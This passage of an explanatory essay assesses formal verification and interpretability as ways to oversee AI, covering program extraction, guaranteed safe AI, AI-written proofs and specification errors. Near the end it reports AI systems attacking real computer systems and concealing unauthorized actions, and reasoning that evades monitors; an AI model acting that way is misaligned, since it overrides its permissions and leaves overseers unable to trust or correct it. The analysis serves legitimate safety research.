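Unlike sampling, a proof about the policy that actually runs can give certainty. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) so that it provably satisfies requirements written by people, and they argue that no other path guarantees control. They expect this to become increasingly routine with progress in automated theorem proving and in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a trained network.

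Tegmark and a team then tried this on a very small scale. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that turns a trained network into a Python program. Each network is trained to convert one or two lists of numbers into another list. Unlike VIPER, MIPS looks inside the network as well as at its outputs, and it works in four stages.

1. **Training.** MIPS searches for the smallest recurrent network that gets every test example right. At position i in the list, the network combines the input xᵢ with its previous internal state to get a new state, hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), and computes the output yᵢ = g(hᵢ).
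2. **Simplification.** Many different sets of weights produce identical outputs. MIPS converts the weights to a simpler equivalent set, then rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Conversion to bits or integers.** The internal states of a network that adds binary numbers form four tight clusters, so two bits are enough to label them. In other tasks the states lie on a regular grid. For instance, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all of the form 1.5k + 0.2, so MIPS can replace them with the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5.
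4. **Search for formulas.** The functions f and g are now lookup tables. MIPS looks for short formulas that reproduce the tables and puts these into a Python loop.

For binary addition, the core of the resulting program amounts to two lines, both of which use the old value of the carry:

```
output    = carry XOR x XOR y
new carry = 1 if carry + x + y is more than 1, otherwise 0
```

To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), the program starts with the last digits, 1 and 1, which give an output of 0 and a carry of 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, plus the carry, again give an output of 0 and a carry of 1. The first digits are both 0, so the output is the carry, 1. The result is 100, or 4. The network had learned this method, which children use to add on paper, from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues then proved by hand, in the verification language Dafny, that the program correctly adds any two binary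 numbers, including those not tested.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to infer each program from example lists, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo could not, so together they solved 43.

The success rate of about half is for networks that already worked perfectly, because Michaud and colleagues dropped every task their networks could not learn. They had also chosen tasks that seemed suitable for this kind of network. MIPS still failed to extract programs for finding the largest number so far or the most frequent one. It extracted one for addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8. In some failures, noise put a few wrong entries in a lookup table, so no neat formula fit it. In others, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, which the method cannot convert.

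An extracted program may still be hard to read. One program for adding the last five numbers contained lines such as "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480". In another version of the same program, each variable stored one of the five numbers. The simplification stage in MIPS can make the difference between two such versions, and MIPS sometimes fails without it.

Binary addition satisfies the premises of the oversight argument unusually well. The inputs are bits, so the program doesn't rely on a detector that could fail. The program is a few lines long, and its specification fits in one sentence. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* presents the same adder as a "toy example" of a method that might scale up, but an agent's task rarely has such a clear definition of a correct answer.

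Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that even an inscrutable system can be required to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, so no one has to read the network. For example, a software agent might propose a script that deletes old log files and attach a proof that the script cannot affect any other folder. A small program would verify the proof and then allow the script to run. The auditor would need to know that this program is sound and that the rule about folders is the right one, but not how the agent chose the script.

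### What a proof needs from the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) groups proposals of this kind under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Such a system has a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper argues that above certain thresholds of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety to standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. In his talk, Tegmark goes further and calls for a ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, which he compares to the ban on selling drugs that lack them.

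That definition doesn't require readability, but a readable policy is one way to give the verifier something it can check. The power-supply proof by Colledanchise and Ögren is a small example of all three components. Its world model consists of assumptions about distances and power use, and its specification is that the battery never runs out.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, doubts that anyone can supply the world model needed for more ambitious guarantees, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be hard to obtain accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove anything strong. Dickson adds that engineers have known of these limits for decades, and is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification in AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

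An old battery is enough to make the world model behind the power-supply proof wrong. Suppose the battery loses 0.2 points of charge per unit of travel instead of 0.1. The subtree that sends the robot back to the charger may take over with just over 15 points left, which is enough for about 75 units of travel, when the charger is 100 units away. The robot would then stop about 25 units short. The proof's reasoning is still valid, but its assumption about how fast the battery drains no longer holds.

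Omohundro replied to Dickson in a comment on the post, agreeing with most of the specific points but drawing different conclusions. He accepts that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of big obstacles. But he argues that past practice may be a poor guide, because AI systems are likely to become much better at mathematics over the next decade and people are likely to face much more powerful adversaries. This is a good answer to the objection that proofs take too much work, but it does not address Dickson's point about missing scientific rules and data, because even a better theorem prover needs true premises.

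*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, applies a similar criticism to particular proposals. The speaker says one of them would take the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes using AI to write verified software tools, but says this cannot replace work on the safety of general AI systems, partly because systems restricted to verified tools would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that guaranteed safe systems could remain competitive. If they are wrong, the legal requirement they propose becomes much more important, because few developers would voluntarily accept a weaker product.

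Dickson's objection is strongest against guarantees about physical outcomes and weakest against guarantees about an agent's own commands. The proof that a steel-rolling program never requests too large a reduction concerns only the program's arithmetic. Whether the slab comes out at the right thickness depends on the steel and the rollers, which no proof about the program covers.

### When proofs become cheap

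Omohundro's expectation about mathematics has held up. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to make formal verification much cheaper. He pointed out that a language model's tendency to make things up matters little here, because a proof checker, which is a small program, rejects any invalid proof and the model can keep trying until one passes. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

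The project started from fuzz tests, programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Claude proved that the compiled test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Earlier projects took far longer; experts spent years verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C.

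According to *Anthropic Develops a Technique for Formally Verifying Existing Software with AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. The program Rocq checks the proofs, so people don't have to read them, but they do have to read the property being proved and the description of the computer that the proof assumes. That description covers a single-threaded program on a modeled processor and operating system, so the proofs do not rule out faults that involve several threads or real hardware. They also do not rule out other kinds of bugs.

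These results weaken the premise that a policy must be small enough for a person to check. Claude's proofs were about compiled machine code, which is much harder to read than any program in the control experiments. A proof requires a policy with an exact meaning and a property someone can write down, but the policy doesn't have to be readable. An automatic prover should now be able to handle the evolved lander's 59 lines or the parcel program's 1,193 lines easily. Readable code still helps engineers correct faults, though.

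The assumption that someone can state the right properties matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells verification services, distinguish two ways a valid proof can be worthless.

A formal model may not match the program it describes. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, it returned essentially the textbook version of the underlying algorithm. That formal model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. In tests of leading language models, nearly all the formal models they wrote had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46 percent on conformance to the code. A formal model that a language model writes after reading a policy therefore has the same weakness as a tree that only describes a network. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical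 translator with a precise definition of the source language. Anthropic's project avoided much of this problem by working directly on the compiled code.

The stated property may also differ from the intended one. In one test, a tool had to formalize the deliberately false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The tool declared x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. A statement with an impossible condition is true whatever follows it, so the false claim became provable. The same could happen with a robot. "If the distance sensor reads below zero, the robot stops" is true of every robot whose sensor never gives a negative reading, including one that never stops.

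Language models make such mistakes often. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into formal language. Its translations passed the compiler 89.5 percent of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5 percent. When language models judged formal specifications of programs, they missed a quarter of the failures. An auditor who lets one model write the policy, the property and the proof would have to read at least the property carefully.

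Imperfect formal models can still reveal real faults. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software kit and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. An engineer can confirm each bug in the actual code, so the formal model doesn't have to be faithful everywhere to help find bugs, but showing that no bugs remain does require a faithful model.

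Anthropic's project also had to rely on sampling at one point. OpenNET reports that Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The researchers ran this interpreter and the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, leaving roughly 850 disagreements. These were known edge cases, but only the test runs, not the proof, could show how often they occur.

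### Agents that read text and images

Whole-agent distillation is not a workable form of oversight today for an agent that reads email or looks through a camera. The October proofs make the code around its neural network easier to verify, but leave the hardest part untouched. Consider a made-up agent that handles invoices:

```
1. if the email asks to change bank details   -> send it to a person
2. if the invoice matches a purchase order    -> pay it
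3. otherwise                                  -> send it to a person
```

A solver could quickly prove that the agent never pays in response to an email labeled as asking for new bank details. But a neural network has to assign that label, and a fraudster will word the email to avoid it. To prove that the network assigns the label correctly, an engineer would need a formal definition of "asks to change bank details" that covers every possible email. Nobody has one, and faster theorem proving does not supply it. The same is true of defining "a pedestrian is in front of the car" in terms of camera pixels.

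Sampling can fill part of the gap. To show with 95 percent confidence that the network mislabels fewer than one email in 100,000, the company would need to test it on about 300,000 emails whose correct labels are known and find no errors. The result would apply to emails like those in the sample, so it may not hold once fraudsters change their tactics.

A better plan is to state properties that do not depend on how the network interprets the email. "Pay only into accounts that a person has approved" and "pay no more than $10,000 a day" refer to account numbers and amounts in the company's own records. An engineer could prove that the payment code obeys both rules, however the network interprets the email. The agent could still pay the wrong supplier or pay an invoice twice, but a fraudster could not redirect the money to a new account. Sprague and Ögren's emergency controller and the file-path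 checks on the software agent also use a small piece of verifiable code to set limits within which the network chooses.

Extracting the network's own algorithm, as MIPS does for addition, would let an auditor go further, but the prospects for doing this with a large language model have worsened. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms inside neural networks, has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither decision shows that full extraction is impossible. But Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on interpretability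 as well as theorem proving, and only theorem proving has advanced as they hoped.

Anthropic's team now works on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company already runs monitors based on them. Rudin's objection to explanations applies to these translations, because they describe a network that still makes the decisions. The monitors have an advantage over a distilled tree, because they examine the network's activity during the decision and might detect a problem in a situation that no one sampled. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

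Priorities have changed partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

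Li and colleagues' tree, which did not fully cover 70 of 500 runs, also relies on the agent's own description of its next step. If that description leaves out what the agent is really trying to do, the node's label will too. The checks on file paths and network addresses do not have this weakness.
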